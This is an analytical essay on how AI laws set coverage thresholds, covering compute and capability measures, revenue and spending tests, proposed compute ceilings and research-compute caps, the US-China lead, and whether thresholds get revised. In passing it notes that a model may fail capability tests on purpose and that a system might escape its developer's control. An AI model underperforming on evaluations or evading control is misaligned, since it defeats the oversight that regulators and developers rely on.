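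The definition also misses specialised systems that do badly on general tests. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a rule could set one threshold for general capability and others for particular dangers, and that the rule would cover a system that met any of them. They concede that proxies such as compute are often easier to administer and explain, and that they make it easier for companies to predict whether they will be covered.

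### Combining many tests into one score

A broad set of benchmarks produces many scores, and a legal threshold is simpler if it uses one. Taking the average doesn't work well, because developers don't run every model on every test and some tests are much harder than others. Statisticians who design school examinations have the same problem. Their usual solution is to estimate the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each test together. The research group Epoch AI uses a version of this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. In its basic form, a model with ability A should score

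expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − d)))

on a test with difficulty d, where s is how sharply scores rise with ability. If d is 140 and s is 0.1, a model with an ability of 140 should score 50 per cent and one with an ability of 150 about 73 per cent. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared, as long as other models link their tests.

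A legislature could attach duties to a value of A, such as 145, as it now does to 10^26 operations. It would first have to decide which tests go into the index, because one built mostly from mathematics and programming tests would reveal little about biological weapons. Hooker therefore wants governments to state which risks worry them and include specialised tests for those risks, alongside a measure of general performance. She would also let the index change as those concerns change.

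Even with the right tests, a combined score can hide a dangerous speciality. If a regulator averaged the scores from a pathogen test and a general test and set the threshold at 63, it would cover a chatbot that scored 65 on both. It would miss a biology model that scored 95 on the pathogen test and 25 on the general test, because that model's average is 60. The separate thresholds that Brundage and colleagues suggest would avoid this, but the regulator would have to keep several numbers up to date.

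### How much AI speeds up AI research

Some proposals focus on a model's ability to do AI research. A model that greatly speeds up its developer's work could lead to much stronger models with little warning to anyone outside the company. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that if governments ever need to slow frontier AI, they should first specify the level of automated AI research at which severe risks become likely. A company that crossed this threshold would get incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

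They do not put a number on that level, and the choice of measure would matter. Suppose AI does a share p of the research work, k times as fast as people did, while people do the rest at their old pace and none of the work overlaps. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If AI does 80 per cent of one company's research work ten times as fast, the company's research as a whole goes about 3.6 times as fast. If AI does the same share of another company's work only twice as fast, research there goes about 1.7 times as fast. A threshold based on the share of work that AI does would treat the two companies alike, although research moves more than twice as fast in the first.

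The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, avoids the calculation. According to Fist and colleagues, it would require reports about models used only inside a company, including any that has shown, unprompted, that it can "materially accelerate or automate" the development of advanced AI. The phrase they quote contains no figure, so someone would have to judge what counts as material.

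Companies hold most of the evidence for either approach. Fist and colleagues want them to publish more about how far they have automated their research, but would leave this largely voluntary and reserve legal mandates for matters such as risk management and incident reporting. Voluntary publication might be enough for outside researchers to follow the trend, but a legal threshold could not rely on it alone, because a company close to the threshold could stop publishing the figure.

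### Compute first, then capability

Heim and Koessler favour compute for the practical reason that a model's abilities become known too late for precautions during training, and this objection applies to all these measures. Developers can test partly trained versions, but weak performance halfway through doesn't show that the finished model will be harmless.

The usual reply is to use both compute and capability. Evaluators test the models above a compute threshold, and each developer's duties depend on the results. If a model turns out to be good at hacking, for example, its developer has to guard against that, such as by restricting who may use the model.

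Heim and Koessler would use their first filter the same way, so they disagree with Hooker mostly about small models with strong abilities, which a compute filter never flags for testing.

A legislature can reasonably lower the compute threshold to cover more models if the immediate duty is only to notify the regulator, secure the model and test it. On the incomplete count that CSIS reported for May 2026, a threshold of 10^26 would have covered three models, and 10^25 about eighteen. A developer could still stop just below the lower threshold, so the regulator also needs a way to bring a model under the rules regardless of its compute, as the Commission can under Annex XIII.

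The AI Act has most of the parts of this design, but in a different order. Once a model passes 10^25 operations, its provider is presumed to owe the full set of systemic-risk duties, including testing. A good test result doesn't remove the other duties by itself, because the provider still has to persuade the Commission that its model is an exception. A true two-step law would impose the heavier duties only after a test had shown a reason for them.

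One round of testing would not be enough because, as Hooker argues, connecting an old model to new tools may make it much more capable without adding to its training compute. The compute threshold would therefore not trigger another test. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and auditors to look again after a new release or a serious incident. The regulator would then depend heavily on the tests, but developers may learn to train for them and a model may fail them on purpose.

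## The case for setting the line by company size

If a law's duties depend on whether a model has a dangerous ability, the model's developer has a reason not to look for that ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this objection to capability thresholds in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), and they think compute thresholds are a poor alternative. They would instead apply the law to developers above a certain size, measured for instance by spending on AI research, and each developer's duties would extend to all its risky work on frontier AI.

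Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan wrote the paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, before Ball joined the White House science office. They discuss whom a law should cover and leave open how strict it should be. The duties they mention range from publishing safety information to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo.

### Risks that no single model carries

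They argue that much of the danger lies outside any one model. A company might guard a powerful new training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. An employee the company failed to vet might sabotage its safety systems. Neither risk depends on how many operations went into training a particular model.

Other risks come from combining a model with other models, people or software. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company that has a very capable AI agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Either might be fairly safe alone, but the two together might not be. A company could also run hundreds of small models in parallel, each trained with far less compute than the threshold. Or it could use a model internally to trade on financial markets, where the risk would also depend on the company's staff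 and other software.

Supporters of setting the line by company size compare AI companies to banks. American law regulates medicines mostly product by product, because a drug doesn't become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. It regulates many financial firms as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. The comparison suits models that a company runs on its own servers and keeps updating, but it suits downloadable models less well, since the company can't change or withdraw copies that other people hold.

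Regulating the company also avoids having to decide when an altered model becomes a new one. California requires a transparency report for every new frontier model and every "substantially modified version", and large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies found in its systems. It would also report major decisions made between those reports, whether or not they involved a new model.

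### Counting dollars instead of operations

The sample statute in Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and they would also consider a threshold based on compute spending alone.

Setting the line by a company's research spending avoids some disputes about which operations count. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and uses another 2 × 10^25 to have an older model write practice problems for it. If the second set of operations counts, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the new model is over the American threshold; otherwise it is under. California's definition, in AGORA's copy of the statute, does not mention generating training data. The company's research spending is the same whether or not those operations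 count.

Spending is hard to disguise when a company is far over the threshold. If the threshold is $1 billion a year, a company that spends $10 billion would have to hide nine tenths of it, while one that spends $1.05 billion could get under by recording some engineers' salaries as customer support. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such tricks to be obvious because they count only five to ten American companies at the frontier. That is plausible as long as those companies spend much more than everyone else.

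One advantage of revenue, the measure the states chose, is that large companies' auditors already check it. Another is that companies want more of it. A developer with $500 million in sales that double every year would have to give up half of next year's sales to stay at $500 million, a high price for avoiding a safety framework. Delaying sales costs less. The state laws use revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company heading for $505 million might move $6 million of sales from December to January and postpone the heavier duties by a year.

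Slow-growing companies have more reason to stay small. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter essay written before the California bill passed, cites France as a place where a threshold distorts growth, because firms there take on more obligations when they reach fifty employees.

### How the states came to use both

The state laws use compute to determine which developers have duties and revenue to determine which of those developers have heavier ones. California's version was partly a concession to opponents. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed models below the compute threshold from the bill.

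New York's original test for a large developer was closer to what Ball and Ramakrishnan propose. It set the line at more than $100 million in compute spending, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, uses California's revenue test instead, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A start-up that spends $250 million on training a frontier model and sells almost nothing would count as a large developer under the old test but not the new one.

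### Three invented developers

Alder is a software company with $40 billion in yearly revenue. It spends $3 billion a year on AI research and has trained twenty models, the largest with 8 × 10^25 operations.

Birch is a start-up with $20 million in revenue. It spends $400 million a year on AI research and has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations.

Cedar has $50 million in revenue, but it belongs to an industrial group with $30 billion. Cedar has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations and spends $700 million a year on AI research. Another company in the group spends $600 million a year on AI research.

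| Developer | Model above 10^26 operations? | Revenue above $500 million? | AI research spending above $1 billion? | Duties under the state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| Birch | Yes | No | No | Basic |
| Cedar | Yes | Yes, counting the group | Only if the group's spending counts | Basic and heavier |

Alder is the kind of company that worries Ball and Ramakrishnan. It could run its twenty models together, or use them to automate its own research, without having any duties under the three state laws. The EU's rules would apply only to its largest model, which is well above 10^25. A revenue test would cover Alder, but the states apply that test only to developers that already meet the compute test.

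The main weakness of requiring a company to be above both thresholds is that the company can avoid the heavier duties by staying below either one. A law that applied to companies above either threshold would cover all three developers, and a company would have to stay below both to avoid those duties.

Revenue would be a poor choice for a law that set the line by company size alone, because a company can have high revenue without developing AI. *More on SB 53* cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. The compute threshold keeps nearly all of them out of the state laws. In New York, for example, companies that only license other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier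 AI Developers* (2026) explains. A threshold based on AI research spending would exclude these companies without a compute threshold.

Even Cedar's duties are narrower than Ball and Ramakrishnan would like. The safety framework California requires must address cybersecurity, internal governance and the company's own use of its models, all of which go beyond the properties of one model. But the framework has to apply only to frontier models, so if Cedar also ran fifty smaller models, it could leave them out.

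Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss mixed designs, such as a law that regulates a whole company once it has trained at least one model above 10^26 operations. They call this a sensible intermediate step, although it keeps some of the problems of counting compute. It would give Birch and Cedar duties covering all their risky work, but it would still not cover Alder.

### Small companies with capable models

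Birch presents the opposite problem. Its model has passed the threshold that the states chose for frontier models, yet Birch doesn't have to publish a safety framework or summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. *More on SB 53* argues that this exemption contradicts the law's own reasoning, because a model of this size doesn't become safer when a start-up trains it. The essay itself considers the risks small and the law too costly for companies of any size.

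Three business associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, made a similar complaint while the bill was before the Assembly. They quoted *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom had commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. The report calls generic company-level thresholds "generally undesirable" because small firms, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, can build influential and risky models.

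DeepSeek is at least as good an argument against the compute threshold as against the revenue test. The company reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters on each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. This is about a thirtieth of the American threshold, so the Californian law would not have covered V3 even without the revenue test.

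Anthropic, a frontier developer that supported the bill, defended the exemption in a letter that the committee reproduces. Anthropic argued that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens. The first argument doesn't apply to Birch, which has already trained such a model. The second is better, because a framework costs a company with a few dozen employees proportionally more than it costs a very large one.

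Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating the largest companies may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They suggest a second set of company rules if the dangerous work stays within a manageable number of firms, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure if it doesn't. They admit that they have no very good answer to the wider problem. They still think the largest companies would need their own rules, because the most advanced systems would create risks that older ones do not. The California legislature also acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation.

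### Money from investors

A company can have plenty of money but little revenue. Suppose investors put $5 billion into Birch, and it raises its research spending from $400 million to $1.5 billion a year while its revenue stays at $20 million. It can now easily afford a compliance department, so the burden of compliance is no longer a reason to exempt it. The states would still exempt it from the heavier duties, possibly for years if it kept its best models for internal research instead of selling access to them.

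A threshold of $1 billion in research spending would cover Birch at once, because Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute also counts planned spending. Under the state laws, even if Birch started selling and its revenue jumped to $3 billion in 2027, it would become a large frontier developer only in 2028.

California's own criteria suggest that revenue is the wrong measure here. The statute requires the Department of Technology to review the definition of a large frontier developer so that it applies to "well-resourced frontier developers", and Birch is now well resourced. Letting a company qualify by either revenue or spending would close the gap. Anthropic's 2026 proposal, which sets its compute line at 10^25, includes tests of both revenue and spending.

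### Dividing a company

If a law counted only the revenue of a single legal entity, a large group could avoid it by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. California prevents this by adding a developer's revenue to that of its affiliates, defined as any person that directly or indirectly controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. Cedar therefore counts as large even though its own sales are modest.

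Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition has no such clause, so Cedar, with $700 million in research spending, would fall below the $1 billion threshold unless a court or regulator added the other company's $600 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect existing legal doctrines to deal with deliberate splitting. For example, courts sometimes disregard the separation between a company and its owners, and banking regulators look for common control. An explicit affiliate rule is safer, though, because a court may see no abuse to correct if a group had ordinary business reasons for placing its AI work in two companies.

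Affiliate rules are harder to apply when ownership is partial. Suppose Cedar's parent sells 70 per cent of the company to independent investors, keeps 30 per cent and signs a contract to buy everything Cedar produces. Cedar still serves the group, but the parent may no longer control it, in which case only Cedar's own $50 million in revenue counts. The Californian definition sets no percentage for control, whereas the American banking statute that Ball and Ramakrishnan cite sets it at 25 per cent of any class of voting shares. Under that rule, the parent's revenue would still count if its 30 per cent stake carried votes.

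Ownership rules do not cover a large company that buys from a small one. *More on SB 53* warns that thresholds can favour big buyers who outsource the regulated work to exempt suppliers. For example, a large company, Alder, could pay a small one, Birch, to train a frontier model. As long as neither controlled the other, Birch would owe only the basic duties as the model's developer.

### Dollar figures lose their meaning too

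The $500 million revenue threshold in the Californian statute does not rise with inflation or with the size of the industry. At 3 per cent inflation, it would be worth about $370 million in today's money after ten years. Industry growth matters more. A developer with $60 million in revenue that doubles its sales every year passes $500 million in the fourth year, and by then some of its competitors may be a hundred times larger.

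Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a company threshold needs changing much less often than a model threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. This is a good reason to expect the same few companies to stay in the lead, but others may also grow past a fixed spending threshold. If research budgets double each year, a company that spends $130 million today will spend over $1 billion in three years without gaining on the leaders.

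*California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, notes that more developers are also likely to cross the compute threshold over the same period. Smaller companies would then depend more on the revenue test to spare them, while a fixed $500 million would spare fewer of them. California's yearly review covers both the revenue and compute figures, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The Department of Technology can only recommend a new figure, and the legislature has to enact it.

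## The case for limiting how much compute goes to AI development

European and American law let a developer train a model of any size, provided it meets the duties that come with that size. Some critics think this is a mistake. They argue that if building a sufficiently capable system is itself dangerous, safety frameworks and incident reports don't remove the danger, so the compute threshold should be a maximum that developers may not exceed.

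Proposals to limit compute are as old as the thresholds. *Taking control* (2023) appeared in the same month as President Biden's executive order. It called on governments to prohibit AI systems above 10^24 operations, which it described as around the size of ChatGPT. A month later, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered draft text for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

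### Ceilings on training runs and clusters

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team wants the United States and China to lead a coalition that postpones superintelligence, possibly for decades. The team defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose four limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and call the figures best guesses.

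| What the agreement limits | Figure | Effect | Reason for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10^24 operations | Prohibited above this | Slightly below models near the state of the art in August 2025, which leaves a margin for better algorithms |
| Further training of a model that already exists | 10^23 operations | Prohibited above this | Between 50 and 100 models were already above 10^24; governments can't stop people using those already published, but can stop large modifications |
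| Training without supervision | 10^22 operations | Approval and monitoring above this | Hobbyists won't reach it by accident, and models of this size have so far seemed harmless |
| Chips outside monitored facilities | 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | Larger clusters must be declared and monitored | Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many; smaller clusters are harder to find |

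The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the American one. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times as much compute as the ceiling allows. Arms treaties have also set limits below what countries already had. Scher and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships.

The cluster limit helps enforce the training limit. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their top speed in low-precision arithmetic, would reach 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. At the slower speed of 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, reaching 10^24 would take five years. A person with a few unmonitored chips could therefore train a small model but could hardly complete a prohibited run. To stop people from combining small clusters, the draft counts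 chips as one cluster if they share a site, have a fast connection or work on the same task.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which calls its plan a "Compute Pause Button", gives looser figures as examples: 10^25 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations a second for a cluster. The two figures are poorly matched, because a cluster of that speed, which contains about 100,000 H100s, would perform 10^25 operations in three days even at 40 per cent of its top speed. Executive Order 14110 used the same cluster figure, but, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains, only to decide which data centres had to be reported. The Pause Button plan would also need chips that count their own operations and stop at a set total, and these are still years from wide use.

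### How the ceilings would come down

Better algorithms weaken a fixed ceiling just as they weaken a fixed threshold. If efficiency triples each year, the estimate Scher and colleagues use, the ceiling would have to fall from 10^24 to about 3.7 × 10^22 after three years, and the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 H100-equivalents to less than one. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

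They would rather stop the algorithms from improving. Their agreement prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence, and training runs above 10^22 operations may use only methods from an approved list. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but without the restriction, the compute ceiling could suddenly fail. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven in a single step, equal to two years of ordinary progress.

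If algorithms improved anyway, the coalition's technical body could change the limits. Scher and colleagues suggest, for instance, that the cluster limit might have to drop to 8 H100-equivalents. The head of that body could impose an urgent change without prior approval, but it would lapse after 30 days unless a council approved it. The United States and China would be the council's first members, each with a veto, so either could prevent an urgent reduction from lasting beyond 30 days.

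Under the Pause Button plan, an expert panel meets regularly and uses capability tests to decide how far to move the compute ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 10^25 operations and a new model matches the best existing one after training with 4 × 10^24. The panel could then lower the ceiling to 4 × 10^24, or further for safety. This avoids a ban on research, but the panel can act only after somebody has found and used the more efficient method.

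### Limiting all research compute

A ceiling on single training runs does not cover the thousands of smaller experiments through which companies find better algorithms. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026, therefore proposes capping the total compute a company uses for research and development. Below the cap, the company would pay a tax that rises with its use. A separate cap on individual training runs would guard against evasion.

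In the essay's proposal, the hard caps are meant for harms that could arrive suddenly, such as a system escaping its developer's control, while the tax is meant for broader social harms that grow gradually and that people need time to adapt to. Both the caps and the tax could change as evidence came in.

If the cap were 300,000 H100-equivalents, a company that already used that many for research could buy more chips only for other purposes. A start-up with 20,000 would be far below the cap and would pay only the lower rates of tax. Such a cap therefore mainly restricts the largest companies, and somebody has to keep deciding what level to set it at.

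### Capping a share

A limit on the share of compute used for research does not require choosing a number of chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how a company could measure and report the share that goes to capabilities R&D.

The company would start by logging everything its chips do. For a research job, the log would record who ran it, on which chips, when, and with what code and data. If an AI agent started the job, the log would identify it. For a customer's request, the log would record the model used, the amount of text, and whether the company later trained on the result.

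Different chips work at different speeds, so the company would then convert its records into one unit, such as hours on an H100. If it counted a newer chip as 2.5 H100s, 1,000 hours on that chip would become 2,500 H100-hours. It would also estimate how much of its hardware was idle, including spare machines and racks not yet in use.

Next, staff and AI classifiers would sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen count as capabilities work anything that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. An experiment that made a model both more honest and better at programming would therefore count as capabilities work, as would generating training data and running AI agents that help with the research. Dean and Larsen concede that capabilities work is hard to define precisely, but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as companies can't get large capability gains from work classified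 as something else.

The company would publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its conversion rates and an estimate of the error. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects it had classed as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be drawn. An outside auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later move it somewhere with stronger penalties for false statements, such as the company's financial reports. They consider this basic procedure too weak to verify a slowdown without further auditing.

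Their two example disclosures show what a cap might do. Without a cap, 64 per cent of the company's compute goes to capabilities R&D and 19 per cent to serving customers. Another 2 per cent serves customers but also feeds into training, which brings the capabilities total to 66 per cent. With the cap, capabilities R&D takes 20 per cent and serving customers 51 per cent. In a company with a million H100-equivalents, the number used for capabilities R&D would fall from 660,000 to 200,000, as long as the total did not grow.

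Three months earlier, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* had proposed minimum shares of compute for other work. Companies would have to use, for example, at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else. They would also agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from others, since either would let compute reserved for customers contribute to AI development.

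The AI Futures Project expects regulators to have great trouble telling safety research from capabilities research. It would therefore make companies publish the results of all research done with the compute set aside for safety and, with some exceptions, the code. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then be giving the improvements to its competitors. But researchers might avoid testing safety methods on the company's best systems, because they would have to reveal how those systems work.

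### Why limit compute instead of capability?

Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capability, but they limit compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. If a prohibition relied on testing trained models, a prohibited system would already exist by the time a test identified it. Governments would then have to control how people run that model as well as how developers train new ones, which would require much more intrusive inspection. The Pause Button plan adds that capability tests can miss dangers nobody thought to test for.

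The AI Futures Project's reason is more about enforcement. A required share applies to every frontier company, and investigators can more easily prove that a company lied about its compute than that an assessor misjudged its risk. Assessors would also face pressure from the companies, and a government could use their judgements to punish a company it disliked.

Yet the AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk itself. In its example, outside assessors would hold each company below a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe a month. Unlike a constant compute share, this would let a company advance faster when it had good evidence of safety, and give it a reason to choose safer methods even if they were less efficient. According to the project's analysis, most of the extra time gained from a constant share also comes while AI is still relatively weak. The project would rather have that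 time later, when the dangers are greater and AI can help more with safety research.

A ceiling also relies more heavily on compute being a good measure of risk than Heim and Koessler's first filter does. A filter set too low puts some harmless models through an unnecessary test, but a ceiling set too low prevents anyone from building them. Scher and colleagues would allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars, but otherwise accept this loss because they think a ceiling set too high could be fatal.

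Their case depends heavily on the probability of disaster. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt, and many people who accepted that estimate would probably agree. Someone who put the chance at one in a million would have little reason to give up decades of better AI. A cap on the share of compute used for AI development is easier to defend at intermediate probabilities, because companies could still improve their models slowly and would have more compute for serving customers.

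### Waiting for a defined danger level

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, would redirect compute only after AI research passes a defined level of danger. It published its full report in August 2026 in response to a letter from over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, who had asked the American government to help develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

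IFP found some evidence that AI companies are close to automating their own research, but less evidence that this would be dangerous. It cites a simple forecast by the research organisation METR that AI will do more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. It also notes that, as of August, Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration in capabilities. Greater automation might only maintain the current rate of progress.

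IFP would therefore offer companies incentives to move compute and staff to safety work, or to wider use of existing AI, only after their automated research had passed the danger level. AI could still improve much faster than it does today. IFP is concerned about extreme cases, such as daily jumps in hacking ability like the one it attributes to Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

The criteria Fist and colleagues set for government action in the meantime also count against an immediate cap. They want measures to affect only work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and to have few downsides if the danger never appears. A 20 per cent cap would restrict all capabilities research, including harmless research. It would do better on another of their criteria, spreading the benefits of existing AI, because more compute would go to serving customers.

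Governments that wait may not recognise the danger level in time. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive limits would be right once companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than do without AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether limits should begin earlier. But they warn that by the time everyone agrees AI has reached that point, it may have passed more dangerous ones too.

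Preparing early would reduce this problem, though it would not settle the dispute. IFP wants the government to fund ways to verify how AI chips are being used, and the AI Futures Project wants companies to try small safety shares of 5 to 20 per cent. Companies could also adopt Dean and Larsen's reporting system before any government decides on a cap. A regulator would then know what share of compute normally goes to capabilities R&D and could act more quickly if IFP's danger level were passed.

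### The American lead over China

The main objection to an American cap is that Chinese companies would carry on and overtake American ones. Scher and colleagues largely accept this objection to a halt by the United States alone. They think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, which is one reason they want an agreement that includes China.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, examined the objection in December 2026 and concluded that a slowdown would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. It estimates that Chinese models are about six or seven months behind, and that Chinese companies would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans closely.

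The difference comes from what ChinaTalk calls drafting, a term for cycling behind another rider to save effort. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. They can also buy older training data at a fraction of its original price. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies will have less to copy, so their progress should slow as well.

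ChinaTalk cites IFP's estimate that the top American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the top Chinese ones, which alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies then recover about half of that lead through distillation. Because each further step in capability requires multiplying the compute used, a company can give up much of its compute and lose relatively little ground.

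A rough calculation using Dean and Larsen's example illustrates the possible effect. Cutting capabilities R&D from 66 to 20 per cent would divide its compute by 3.3. If Chinese companies changed nothing, the American advantage in research compute would fall from 16-fold to a little under fivefold. If the lead depends on the logarithm of that ratio, as IFP's reasoning suggests, it would shrink from 13 months to about seven and a half. Distillation might then halve the lead to less than four months, compared with about six and a half today.

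This is a considerable loss, and the figures behind it are uncertain. ChinaTalk itself describes the evidence on distillation as scarce. If Chinese companies depend on American models less than ChinaTalk suggests, an American slowdown would slow them less. The American compute advantage could also shrink if China obtained more chips.

Longer delays before release would protect the American lead better, according to ChinaTalk. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it. But the Americans would go on developing AI at full speed. The delay would give them more time to test a model before the public uses it, but it would not protect against a dangerous model that they use for their own research.

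The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely. It adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so racing ahead might give China better models to steal. A slower pace would allow time to improve security. If China came close to taking the lead, the United States could lift the limits.

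To do that in time, American officials would have to know how large the lead was. Epoch AI's estimate of seven months is based on model release dates. ChinaTalk thinks this understates the American lead by about two months, because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. If Chinese companies also began to hold models back, public releases would no longer give much warning.

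## Do governments change the number once it is set?

Neither the EU nor any of the three American states has yet changed its compute threshold. The state laws are too new for this to mean much, since California's took effect only in January 2026. The European figure is older, and governments and experts have already asked for a new one. A government can revise such a number often, as two American presidents did when they raised the main limit on computer exports five times between July 1999 and January 2002.

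### The Commission's unused power

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold by delegated act when that is necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission adopts a delegated act by itself, under a power that the European Parliament and the member states have given it. The new figure becomes law unless one of them objects within three months, or within six if either asks for more time.

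On 9 April 2026, Bertuzzi reported for the news service MLex that experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the compute threshold in Article 51 of the AI Act, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). He called the threshold outdated because it reflects the technology of 2023, and he expected tens of models to pass it within months. Three months after his report, the EU amended other parts of the Act but did not change Article 51.

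Bertuzzi complains that too many models will pass the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. But Article 51(3) also mentions better algorithms, which are a reason to lower it. The Commission therefore has to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold, and by how much.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove the presumption of systemic risk from about fifteen models and leave it on three, based on the incomplete count that CSIS reported for May 2026. A model at 3 × 10^25 operations could still belong to the systemic-risk class if its capabilities matched those of the best models, but the Commission would have to prove it. That might be more work for a unit with 36 staff than answering the providers who contest the presumption today.

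Bertuzzi sees a conflict between keeping the rules up to date and keeping them predictable. A provider that had spent a year preparing a model at 3 × 10^25 for the start of fines in August 2026 would have wasted some of that work if the Commission had raised the threshold in July. If the Commission had lowered it instead, providers with models newly above the threshold would have had almost no time to prepare. A long transition period would give those providers enough time, but it would not prevent the wasted work when the threshold is raised.

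### How 10^26 outlived the order that introduced it

The United States did not change its threshold before revoking the order that set it. Executive Order 14110 set 10^26 operations as a temporary threshold, to apply until the Secretary of Commerce chose a better one. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule that kept 10^26, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order.

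California had meanwhile used the same number in the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have let the state's Government Operations Agency replace the definition by regulation. If the agency had not done so by 1 January 2027, the original definition would have stayed in force until it did. The bill would also have raised its dollar amounts each year for inflation, even if the agency did nothing.

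Early versions of SB 53, which California passed a year later, gave a similar power to the state's Attorney General, who could have adjusted by regulation which developers the law covered. The legislature removed that power before the final vote. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, this was one of several changes made to address opponents' concerns. Other changes dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

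The committee lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents of the bill. It lists the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association as opposed unless the bill changed. It does not say which of these groups objected to the Attorney General's power. The final law replaces that power with only a yearly set of recommendations from the Department of Technology, and the legislature can ignore them.

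New York and Illinois then copied the 10^26 definition almost word for word. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026, first published by Lawfare), the Illinois law does not explicitly give any agency the power to make rules. New York's financial regulator has some rule-making power, and Bullock thinks it could use that power to strengthen the transparency requirements.

No legislature in this sequence had to work out for itself how much compute makes a model dangerous. Hooker had complained in 2024 that the executive order included no explanation for the 10^26 figure, but the states adopted it anyway.

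### California's two reviews

The Department of Technology must send its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. When signing SB 53, the Governor of California (2025) presented this yearly review as the law's way of keeping up with new technology. However, the statute's instructions suit some revisions better than others.

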